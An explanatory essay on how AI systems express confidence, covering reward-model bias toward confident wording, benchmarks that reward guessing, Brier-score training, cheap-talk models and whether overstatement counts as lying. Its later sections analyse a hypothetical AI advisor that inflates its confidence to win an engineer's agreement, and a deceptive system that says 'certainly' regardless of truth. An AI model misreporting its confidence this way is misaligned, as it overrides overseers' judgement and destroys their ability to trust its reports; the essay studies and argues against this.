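Leng and colleagues tested for this by adding random confidence scores to pairs of answers, one of which was already marked as better. Low scores were between 0 and 3, and high scores between 7 and 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer a low one, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than before the scores were added.

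Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores. The reward models therefore probably didn't learn to favour "Confidence: 9" directly from raters. They may have generalised a preference for confident wording to numerical scores.

The language models showed a similar pattern. Before preference training, they gave a wide range of confidence scores when answering common-sense questions, but afterwards most of their scores were near the top of the scale. When Leng and colleagues ran ordinary preference training themselves, it generally made the models more accurate but worse calibrated.

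In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested verbal hedges on five reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers from four sets of questions. Overall, all five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge, though one model scored hedged wrong answers higher on a single set of general questions. On school maths problems, four of the five scored the hedged version higher less than 6% of the time.

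Fein and colleagues also measured how often each reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one. When only the right answer carried a hedge, this accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, across five drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points. They write the average as "22.6%" in their main text, but because it is in percentage points, a reward model with 70% accuracy would fall to about 47%, not 54%. The leaderboard's top model scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one on only 46% of exam questions from a wide range of subjects.

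Some penalty for hedging is reasonable. Fein and colleagues think a reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. With this ranking, hedging lowers the language model's reward when its answer is right and raises it when its answer is wrong. But the ranking alone doesn't ensure that honest hedging increases the average reward. A model that is 80% sure is right four times as often as it is wrong, so hedging increases its average reward only if the gain from hedging a wrong answer is more than four times the loss from hedging a right one.

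The reward models' preference for direct answers also depended little on whether they could identify the right answer. On the exam questions, the top model preferred the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it could not.

Fein and colleagues corrected this without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. They averaged the lists for hedged answers and the lists for direct answers, then subtracted one average from the other to find the direction that corresponds to hedging. They then removed each answer's component in that direction, so that it could no longer affect the reward.

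After this correction, hedging the right answer changed accuracy by less than four points for every model. The top model now preferred the direct version 65% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 34% when it could not, which is much closer to rewarding hedges only when they are warranted. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. However, Fein and colleagues did not train language models with the corrected reward models, so they did not show that the correction improves their hedging.

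Leng and colleagues trained language models with their two remedies. One adjusts the reward model so that high stated confidence raises the score of a preferred answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. Compared with ordinary preference training, this remedy reduced one model's calibration error on school maths by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adds a bonus:

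bonus = 2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

If an answer scores 1 above the average, the model gains 0.8 for stating 90% confidence and loses 0.8 for stating 10%. The gain and loss are reversed if the answer scores 1 below the average. The model therefore gets more reward by stating high confidence only in its better answers.

Neither remedy requires anyone to know the right answer. This makes both easy to apply, but it also means they treat the answer raters prefer as correct. If the raters were engineers who shared the chief engineer's doubts about servicing pumps less often, both methods would teach the AI system to state low confidence in that conclusion, however good its evidence.

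### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Many tests of language models have an answer key, but their scoring can also discourage honesty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with some false statements.

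Models will always face questions they can't answer reliably. Kalai and colleagues show that this follows from the statistics of learning from text, even if the text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such a model could avoid these errors by admitting ignorance, but later training may teach it not to.

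If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected score for answering is the probability of being right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing always has the higher expected score.

Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly without guessing, and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. On those 40, one model guesses and the other answers "I don't know."

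| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Admits when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The guesser wins the ordinary test even though 30 of its answers are false. A penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer reverses the result. With this penalty, if a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. This is positive only if p is above 75%. Answering gains 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and loses 0.6 at 60%.

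Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 in this example. (Their paper misprints it as 2.) They want to add such penalties to the tests that developers already compete on. A separate test for false statements would discourage guessing less, because a model that guessed could still score higher on all the others.

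However, this scoring rewards a system for admitting ignorance but not for hedging accurately. The AI system in the pump example is 80% confident, so it should answer when the threshold is 75%, but it would earn the same points for saying "certainly" as for saying "80%". Testers could learn more by changing the threshold. If the system answered at 75% and declined at 90%, they could infer that its confidence was between the two.

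Developers can also use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 20,000 questions about short passages, many of which lacked some of the necessary information. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, it answered 63.0% of similar questions correctly.

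They then measured its calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers. The result was 0.37, the same as for a model that is right 63% of the time but claims 100% confidence in every answer. Right-or-wrong scoring had not rewarded the model for stating lower confidence.

The original model was already badly calibrated, so the training did not create this overconfidence. Its calibration error on these questions was 0.53, and the error fell after training largely because the trained model was right more often. The harm is clearer on six other sets of questions, where training barely changed accuracy but raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

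### Language models as graders

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests and found that four use language models to grade answers. They warn that these graders sometimes mark a wrong answer correct when it sounds convincing.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether tone alone can influence these graders. They had five small language models compare pairs of summaries, and reworded one summary in each pair to sound more assertive without changing its facts. The rewording moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the assertive summary. When the graders had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the shift grew to 8% to 14%. The researchers suggest that the assertive tone earned extra credit under criteria such as fluency.

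A stricter procedure nearly removed the effect. The graders first wrote notes with supporting quotations, then had to base their scores only on those notes. With this procedure, the assertive rewrite shifted no more than 2% of verdicts. The study reports no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Larger models might also grade better.

Tapwal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, in which language models penalized expressions of uncertainty in the answers they graded, while human graders did not. If this is generally true, developers who replace human raters with models to save money will further discourage hedging.

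### How well models hedge now

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often models hedge without being asked to. In May 2026, they asked five publicly downloadable models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a crucial detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise, they usually answered as if the question were complete.

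The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers, so a hedge was a reason to check an answer. But a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed 75.3% of the errors.

Sadi and colleagues summarize this with AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer sounds less sure than a random right one, with ties counted as half. Hedges unrelated to correctness would score 0.5, and perfectly placed ones would score 1. The five models together scored 0.56, partly because in about two thirds of such pairs neither answer had a hedge, so the wording gave almost no clue which was right.

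The researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but treated "likely" as a plain statement, so the share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt may be lower than 75.3%. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The incomplete questions don't explain the lack of hedging, because the models hedged only 22% of their wrong answers even when the questions were complete.

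Models may hedge consistently, but in their own way. If a model always said "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, its users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model the same question many times and treated it as confident in a claim if its other answers rarely contradicted that claim. Then they calculated its average confidence when it used a given hedge.

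Different hedges meant nearly the same thing. For GPT-5, the confidence levels they conveyed typically differed from their average by only 16%, or about 13 points if that average were 80%. Their meanings also changed with the subject. Liu and Cohan used one set of GPT-5's answers to work out what each hedge meant, then used those meanings to estimate the model's confidence in other answers. The estimates were off by about 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on different ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges were more stable, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but they differed even less from one another.

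### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to restore calibration by changing the reward. Their model gives an answer and a stated confidence, and earns:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true credence gives the best expected score.

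Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right. If it states 80%, it earns 0.96 when right and −0.64 when wrong, for an average of 0.64. If it states 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.60. Overstating its confidence therefore lowers its expected reward.

The reward for correctness is still necessary. If the model earned points only for calibration, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that, when both correctness and calibration are rewarded, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is.

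The table compares this reward with right-or-wrong scoring.

| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Similar to training | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | Right or wrong only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other sets | With Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers trained the model on maths problems instead, the calibration error on maths fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy again hardly changed.

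The new reward improved calibration much more than telling the model to think about its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained on right-or-wrong scoring, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 without the instruction.

But on unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, about the difference between "80%" and "certainly" in the pump example. These results come from a single small model, and calibration may carry over to new subjects better in larger ones.

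Before the maths training, the researchers also fine-tuned one version of the model, training it further on 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty. This reduced its calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned.

### From numbers to ordinary prose

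In these experiments, the model stated its confidence as a number in a separate field after its answer. Damani and colleagues did not test whether the model also became better at choosing between "will", "probably" and "might" in an ordinary paragraph.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, give reason to doubt that it would. They tested whether the wording of 16 models matched the models' confidence, which they again estimated from how consistent each model's answers were. For each claim, they measured the gap between how decisive the wording was and how confident the model was, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI system is 80% confident and writes that the change "will reduce breakdowns", the gap is about 0.2.

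The models' wording matched their confidence poorly, and telling them to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Existing calibration methods mostly failed to improve the match, and some made it worse, possibly because they adjust confidence to match accuracy. If a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, but only 60% of such answers are right, calibration requires it to sound 60% sure, while matching its own confidence requires it to sound certain.

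Liu and colleagues had more success with detailed instructions that told models to reflect on their confidence and then express it in words. The instructions improved the match between the models' wording and their confidence by up to 61%, and people who compared the answers preferred the new ones 83% of the time. The instructions do not retrain the model, so they work only while in use. The researchers knew of only one earlier method designed to improve this match, and it required access to the model's internal workings.

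A developer could avoid part of the problem by having the AI system write its report as usual and show its confidence, such as "80%", next to the main conclusion. This works for a single conclusion, but a long report may contain dozens of claims, and a number beside each would make it tedious to read. Without the numbers, the engineer would have to rely on the wording of each claim.

The Brier score also requires a right answer to compare with the model's. Damani and colleagues used questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right answer to whether this company should service its pumps less often. The system would have to apply what it learned from quiz and maths questions to a new kind of problem, and their model was least well calibrated on new kinds of problems.

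## What does overstating confidence cost when the advisor believes the conclusion is true?

Suppose training has calibrated the AI system, so that 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. It could still tell the chief engineer "95%", because it believes its conclusion about the pumps and expects the higher number to persuade her. The harm from overstating only becomes clear over many claims, including the ones the system was wrong about. If the conclusion about the pumps is true, the company benefits and the overstatement may seem harmless.

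### The average cost of one overstatement

The Brier score, which developers have used to train language models, began as a way of grading weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. Each claim's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. (Brier's own version gives exactly twice this number.) If the system says "80%", it scores 0.04 when the claim is true and 0.64 when it is false. If it says "95%", it scores 0.0025 or 0.9025. At a credence of 80%, it can expect these averages:

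saying "80%": 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

saying "95%": 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825

More generally, an advisor who has credence p and states q can expect a score of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the advisor's uncertainty, and no choice of words can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the credence, which is 0.0225 for "95%" and 0.04 for "certainly". Understating the credence by the same amount is penalized equally, so "65%" receives the same penalty as "95%".

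Other proper scoring rules give different penalties. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also discuss the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under that rule, an advisor with a credence of 80% has an expected penalty of about 0.50 for saying "80%" and 0.64 for saying "95%". The expected penalty for saying "certainly" is infinite, because the claim might be false and the advisor has given that outcome zero probability.

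A worse score matters to the chief engineer only if it leads to worse decisions. Suppose she acts on a claim when its probability is above a threshold t, because she gains 1 − t if the claim is true and loses t if it is false. Acting on a claim with probability p then gains her p − t on average. If the system's credence is 80% and it says "95%", she makes a mistake only if her threshold lies between those two numbers. With a threshold of 90%, she acts when she shouldn't and loses 0.1 on average. With a threshold of 50% or 99%, she makes the same decision either way. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, her average loss is (q − p)² ÷ 2, where p is the system's credence and q is the probability it states. This is half the expected increase in the Brier score.

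Brier wrote that a forecaster who claims certainty without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself", because his score will suffer. That is a good reason for honesty if the forecaster cares about his score. It doesn't apply to an advisor who cares only whether the engineer accepts the conclusion, because the engineer is harmed by the mistake instead.

### Overstating only true conclusions

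Overstatement does improve the score when the claim is true, from 0.04 to 0.0025 in the example. But an advisor can't overstate only its true conclusions, because it can't identify which of its 80% claims are true. If it could, it would assign 100% to those and 0% to the rest.

The system can only overstate conclusions it believes. If it is well calibrated, one in five of the conclusions it holds with 80% confidence will be false. Saying "95%" instead of "80%" improves its Brier score by 0.0375 when the claim is true and worsens it by 0.2625, seven times as much, when the claim is false. True claims are only four times as common as false ones, so overstating worsens the score on average.

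An advisor could tell fewer falsehoods by overstating only claims it is at least 95% confident in. But these claims need overstatement least, since an honest "95%" already supports them strongly. The advisor would be more tempted to overstate claims it is 80% confident in, and it is wrong about those more often.

The share of overstatements that back false claims may also be higher than one in five, because the system has a reason to overstate only when it expects the engineer to object. Suppose it is 80% confident in each of 100 claims and 20 of them are false, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. The engineer doubts 20 of the claims, and she is better at spotting the false ones because she knows things about the pumps that the system doesn't, so 10 of the 20 she doubts are false. If the system says "95%" only about the claims she doubts, half of its overstatements will back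 false claims.

### A hundred claims at "95%"

Overstatement also hides the difference between strong claims and weaker ones. Suppose a calibrated advisor is 95% confident in each of 50 claims and 70% confident in each of another 50, but says "95%" about all of them. On average, 47.5 of the first group and 35 of the second will be true, or 82.5 in total. The overseer acts on any claim she thinks is more than 90% likely, without checking it.

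A threshold of 90% makes sense if acting on one falsehood does as much harm as acting on nine truths does good. The last column of the table therefore counts each truth as a gain of 1 and each falsehood as a loss of 9.

| | Truths acted on | Falsehoods acted on | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor states its real credences | 47.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Advisor always says "95%" and the overseer believes it | 82.5 | 17.5 | −75 |
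| Advisor always says "95%" and the overseer knows that 82.5% are true | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trusting overseer acts on 35 more true conclusions than she would have with an honest advisor, but also on 15 more false ones. She would have done better to ignore her advisor.

The advisor might reply that her threshold is too strict. If acting on a false claim did only as much harm as acting on a true one did good, she should act on all 100 claims. But then her threshold should be 50%, and an honest "70%" would be enough to persuade her. By saying "95%", the advisor overrides her judgement about how much certainty the decision needs, without letting her know that they disagree.

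The overseer who has learned the real rate avoids all the falsehoods but loses the 47.5 truths that an honest advisor would have given her. She can't recover them by correcting the number, because she doesn't know which claims the advisor was really 95% confident in. An advisor that said "82.5%" about every claim would be perfectly calibrated but still of no use to her.

For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. For yes-or-no claims, sharp forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. They argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, improves with both. It averages about 0.129 when the advisor states its real credences, 0.144 when it says "82.5%" every time, and 0.160 when it says "95%" every time. The second score is worse than the first because the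 advisor merges the groups, even though it doesn't exaggerate overall.

Dropping uncertainty altogether merges every group into one. The meteorologist Murphy wrote in 1993 that this practice "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value" (quoted in Brown, *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*).

A trusting overseer may take a long time to learn the real rate and could keep losing until then. In the feedback experiments, people often missed exaggerations of about 15 points, and the exaggeration here averages 12.5 points.

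### What an advisor with a known bias can convey

Once a listener understands that an advisor tends to exaggerate, she can allow for it, and the advisor can allow for that in turn. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this problem in what economists now call cheap talk, which is communication that is free to send and that the listener can't verify. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They showed that if the two want different things, the sender will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth. The closer their preferences are, the more the sender can convey. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such ranges exist and confirmed the theorem.

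*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a standard example that fits the pump case well. Suppose the AI system's credence could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. The engineer wants her belief to match that credence. The system wants her belief to be 15 points above it, perhaps because it thinks she is too cautious. Each loses the square of the distance between her belief and the one they want, so her loss is still (q − p)².

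If she took the system's numbers literally, it would add 15 points, and if she subtracted 15 to correct for that, it would add 30. The exact numbers soon become meaningless, and she can believe only two messages, "my credence is below 20%" and "my credence is above 20%". Her own estimate is then the midpoint of the range she hears, which is 10% for the first message and 60% for the second.

The boundary is at 20% because a system with that credence wants her to believe 35%, which is 25 points from either answer. A system with a lower credence prefers the first message and one with a higher credence prefers the second, so neither has a reason to lie about which side of the boundary it is on.

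At a credence of 80%, the system wants her to believe 95%, but she ends up believing 60%. If she could rely on it to be honest, she would believe 80%. Honesty would also be better by the system's own standard. If she always believed its true credence, she would always be 15 points below where it wants her, and its average loss would be 0.0225. With only two usable messages, its average loss is about 0.066. Wolitzky notes that both sides prefer more informative communication in this example. But once she trusts the system's numbers, it can gain by exaggerating the next one, so she needs a reason to believe it won't.

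With a bias of five points, the system can credibly send only three different messages, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. With a bias of 25 points or more, she can learn nothing from the system's messages. Wolitzky points out that she also can learn nothing from an advisor who wants a yes whatever the truth is.

An advisor who only wants a yes can still give useful information when there is more than one proposal. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and earns the same from either. He has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, the engineer might believe the system about which of two maintenance plans is stronger even if she ignores the word "certainly". An advisor who says "95%" about everything doesn't convey even that comparison.

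The model assumes that the engineer knows the system's bias exactly, reasons perfectly about it and can't check anything. Real listeners often take exaggerated confidence at face value, so an advisor's exaggeration may go unnoticed for a while. The model describes what listeners can still learn from the advisor once they have noticed.

### Why surprising truths suffer most

The engineer's loss of trust affects some claims much more than others. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds:

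odds after the assertion = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the system makes such an assertion when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose it says "certainly" for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a ratio of 9. The engineer starts out giving the claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, so hearing "certainly" brings her to odds of 1 to 1, or 50%.

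If the system begins to say "certainly" about claims it holds less firmly, it will use the word for a few more truths and many more falsehoods, for example 96% of true claims and 24% of false ones. The ratio of these two rates falls to 4, and the word now brings her only to odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

| Belief before hearing "certainly" | After, with a ratio of 9 | After, with a ratio of 4 |
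|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 50% | 31% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% |

If the engineer already expected a conclusion, she will accept it whether or not the advisor overstates its confidence. Overstating does the most damage to claims that she doubts but would have found plausible from a fully credible advisor. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise her confidence in such a claim from 50% to 90% if the advisor were fully credible, but only from 31% to 64% if it overstates. When the advisor says "95%" about all 100 of its claims, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the number doesn't change anyone's mind.

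The system may have already lost the credibility it needs for its surprising claim about the pumps by exaggerating a dozen routine findings that the engineer would have accepted anyway.

She also has to consider that the system may be trying to deceive her. A deceptive system can say "certainly" about any claim, true or false, and she can't tell the difference. Suppose she thinks there is a one in seven chance that the system is deceptive, and that otherwise it is honest and uses "certainly" with a ratio of 9. She should then expect to hear the word for about 91% of true claims and 23% of false ones. The ratio is again 4, even though the honest system never exaggerated.

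If honest systems also exaggerate, the person they advise loses a way to tell them from deceptive ones. Suppose honest systems said "certainly" only when they were almost sure. A system that was wrong a fifth of the time when it said "certainly" would then stand out, and its developers would have reason to investigate. If well-meaning systems overstate their confidence to get true conclusions accepted, that error rate has an innocent explanation.

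### When listeners already discount

The best argument for overstatement is that listeners may expect it. If every professor calls his students outstanding, one who calls a student "good" may keep her from getting a job she deserves. Similarly, suppose the correct probability is 80%, but the engineer subtracts 15 points from any probability an AI system gives her. An answer of 80% would lead her to believe 65%, while an overstated answer of 95% would lead her to believe the correct figure.

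Economists have shown that this kind of arrangement can last. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies senders who face some penalty for lying, or whose audience includes people who believe whatever they hear. These senders exaggerate, but sophisticated listeners can work out the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) explains why a sender can't simply stop exaggerating. Listeners expect exaggeration, so if the sender told the truth, they would think the facts were less favourable than they are.

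This argument, though, requires an accurate estimate of how much the listener subtracts. If the engineer subtracts only 5 points, "95%" leaves her at 90%, which is 10 points too high, while an honest "80%" would have left her only 5 points too low.

The discount also has to be the same for everyone who hears the claim. If the engineer forwards the report to a board that takes it literally, she will believe 80% and the board 95%. No single number gives both the right belief. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) found in a related model that naive listeners can make communication more precise than it would be if everyone were strategic, but that exaggerated language then leads to biased decisions.

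People seem to vary a lot in how far they correct for an overconfident advisor, and Stanciu and Fiser could not explain why their participants did. An AI system would find it hard to guess how much a particular engineer discounts its confidence. Participants also based their own confidence almost entirely on that of the advisor they followed, and ignored how sure the other advisor was. Stanciu and Fiser suggest that overconfidence could grow in this way as information passes from person to person.

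Probabilities also stop at 100%. To make up for a discount of 15 points, the system would have to describe a claim it holds at 90% as "105%" likely. For any claim it holds above 85%, the most it can say is "100%", which the engineer will discount to 85%. If she acts only above 90%, she will reject even the claims it holds at 99%. Kartik's model has the same problem. When the scale has a top, senders with the most favourable information all use the highest messages, and listeners can't fully tell them apart. Listeners can recover the truth completely, as Kartik and colleagues describe, only if the scale has no upper limit, as with a stock price.

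Odds have no upper limit, so in principle the system could exaggerate those instead. If the engineer halved all odds, the system could double them, turning 4 to 1 into 8 to 1, and 99 to 1 into 198 to 1. But she would then have to treat 99 to 1 and 198 to 1 as very different, even though they are about 99% and 99.5%. If the system used ordinary words instead of odds, it could not exaggerate beyond "certainly".

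Finally, the effect of overstating confidence depends on what the listener learns. A listener with enough records of past predictions can correct for consistent exaggeration. Brier reports on 85 rain forecasts in which it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and he recommends that the forecaster adjust his scale. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people can also partly detect unjustified confidence without seeing results.

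The engineer may subtract 15 points from an honest system's estimates because other advisors exaggerate. With enough results, she will see that its 80% claims come true 80% of the time and that she has no reason to subtract anything. If the system instead inflates 80% to 95%, she will see that its 95% claims come true only 80% of the time, and she will keep subtracting 15 points.

Exaggeration works even less well if she subtracts 15 points because she distrusts machines in general. She learns from her records that this system's "95%" means 80%, then subtracts another 15 points for that distrust and believes 65%. She would believe 80% only if the system said "110%", which is not a possible probability.

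## May an honest AI state more certainty than it has?

Exaggeration tends to make listeners' beliefs less accurate and to damage the advisor's credibility. These practical objections would be much weaker if the AI system could be sure that nobody would notice and that the company would benefit. It might still be wrong to tell the chief engineer "certainly" at a credence of 80%, most obviously because the answer would be a lie.

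### Is it a lie to overstate a claim you believe?

On the usual definition, a speaker lies by stating something she believes to be false. The system believes its conclusion, so by this definition it isn't lying. But the definition treats belief as all or nothing, so it doesn't settle whether a speaker lies when she asserts a claim she thinks is 40% likely. *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (Marsili, 2014) proposes that a speaker lies if she asserts something she thinks is more likely to be false than true. In one of the paper's examples, Niels thinks there is a 60% chance that Erwin's cat is dead, but when Erwin asks whether it is, he answers "No". By this test Niels is lying, although he is far from sure that the cat is dead.

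By this test, the system doesn't lie if it tells the engineer that "servicing the pumps less often will reduce breakdowns", because it thinks this is 80% likely to be true. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili discusses a similar case, in which a political leader tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction when he thinks this is about 75% likely. Marsili considers the statement inaccurate and perhaps misleading, but not a lie.

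The system still isn't lying if it adds "certainly". Marsili imagines Pablo, who is unsure whether it is raining in Madrid but says that it is "definitely" raining. Pablo invites people to trust him when he has no grounds for what he says, but Marsili thinks he is guessing or bullshitting, which in philosophy means speaking without regard for the truth, rather than lying. The system has better grounds for its claim than Pablo has for his, so it isn't lying if he isn't.

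This verdict assumes that "certainly" makes a claim more forceful without changing its content. If the word is part of the content, "it will certainly work" means "I am certain that it will work", which a system with a credence of 80% knows is false. Marsili rejects this as the usual meaning, because it would make someone insincere for saying "certainly" about a claim she thinks 90% likely. He accepts, though, that people sometimes use such words literally, and that his ordinary test then applies. By that test, a system with a credence of 80% would be lying if it said "I am certain that this will work" or "the probability is 95%". It is odd to judge "95%" more harshly than the usual "certainly", which exaggerates more.

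The effect of the system's "certainly" also depends on what the engineer asks. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare two questions that "Jane probably left the party" could answer. If the question was "Who left the party?", the word "probably" weakens the speaker's commitment to the answer. If it was "Who probably left the party?", the probability is part of the answer. Similarly, if the engineer asks "Will it work?", "certainly" strengthens a claim the system believes. If she asks "How likely is it to work?", "certainly" is a false answer. But the ethics of the case seem unlikely to depend on which question she happened to ask.

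Marsili's work also helps explain why overstatement seems worse than understatement. If a speaker thinks a claim is 75% likely, "certainly" and "perhaps" may be equally far from her actual confidence, and the Brier score would penalize them equally. Yet people tend to regard "perhaps" as prudent and "certainly" as misleading. According to Marsili, this is because "certainly" both expresses more confidence and commits the speaker more strongly to the claim, so an advisor who overstates gives a stronger guarantee than she can back.

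### What a plain statement commits a speaker to

A statement can break the rules of honest speech without being a lie. In *Knowing and asserting* (1996), Timothy Williamson compared assertion to a game with rules, then defended a single rule for it, that you must assert something only if you know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that, on this view, asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to do so.

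Ordinary conversation offers some support. People often answer a statement with "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. And "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true.

Lotteries offer further support. Suppose you hold one of 20 million tickets in a lottery with a single winner. *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) suggests that you may say "It's probably a loser" but not "It's a loser", because you don't know that it is. If a probability of 99.999995% doesn't entitle you to a plain statement, 80% doesn't entitle the system to one either. "Servicing the pumps less often will reduce breakdowns" would then break the rule even if it turned out to be true. Someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks she knows something has an excuse for asserting it, but the system doesn't, because it is aware that its credence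 is only 80%.

Many philosophers find this rule too strict. Some require only that the claim be reasonable to believe, and a credence of 80% might meet that standard. Others let the standard vary with what the listener needs. Nobody chatting about who will win a football match expects the speaker to know. An engineer deciding how to maintain a city's water supply needs stronger grounds, so the variable standard could also rule out the plain statement here.

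In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet defends a rule that we should assert only what is certain, rather than only what we know. Certainty here means how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and he thinks the context determines how much support is enough. This would make "certainly" no more demanding than a plain statement. The lottery example even suggests that it can be less demanding, since "It's quite certain that it's a loser" seems acceptable when "It's a loser" does not. Similarly, Rathi and colleagues found that people relied more on answers beginning "The answer is" than on those beginning "I am confident that it is". Banning the word "certainly" while letting a model state every conclusion flatly would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

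Benton and van Elswyk argue that a plain statement represents the speaker as knowing, and that a hedge cancels this impression and reduces the speaker's responsibility. That is why "Jane left the party, I believe, but I don't know that she did" sounds natural, while "Jane left the party, I believe; indeed, I know that she did" sounds strange. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk turns this into a rule that speakers must have the degree of support their words signal, whether or not they hedge, so "probably" requires that the claim be probable and a plain statement requires knowledge.

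Van Elswyk explains why a language needs hedges by imagining one without them. A speaker who didn't know something would have to keep quiet or pretend to know, and both would be bad for her listeners. Hedges let her share the information she has and warn listeners that relying on it is risky. The AI system can hedge too, so it can't defend saying "certainly" by claiming that its only alternative was silence.

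The table applies these accounts to the pump case.

| Question | "It will reduce breakdowns" | "It will certainly reduce breakdowns" | "It is 80% likely to reduce breakdowns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system think the claim more likely false than true? | No, so it isn't lying | No, unless "certainly" is part of the claim | No |
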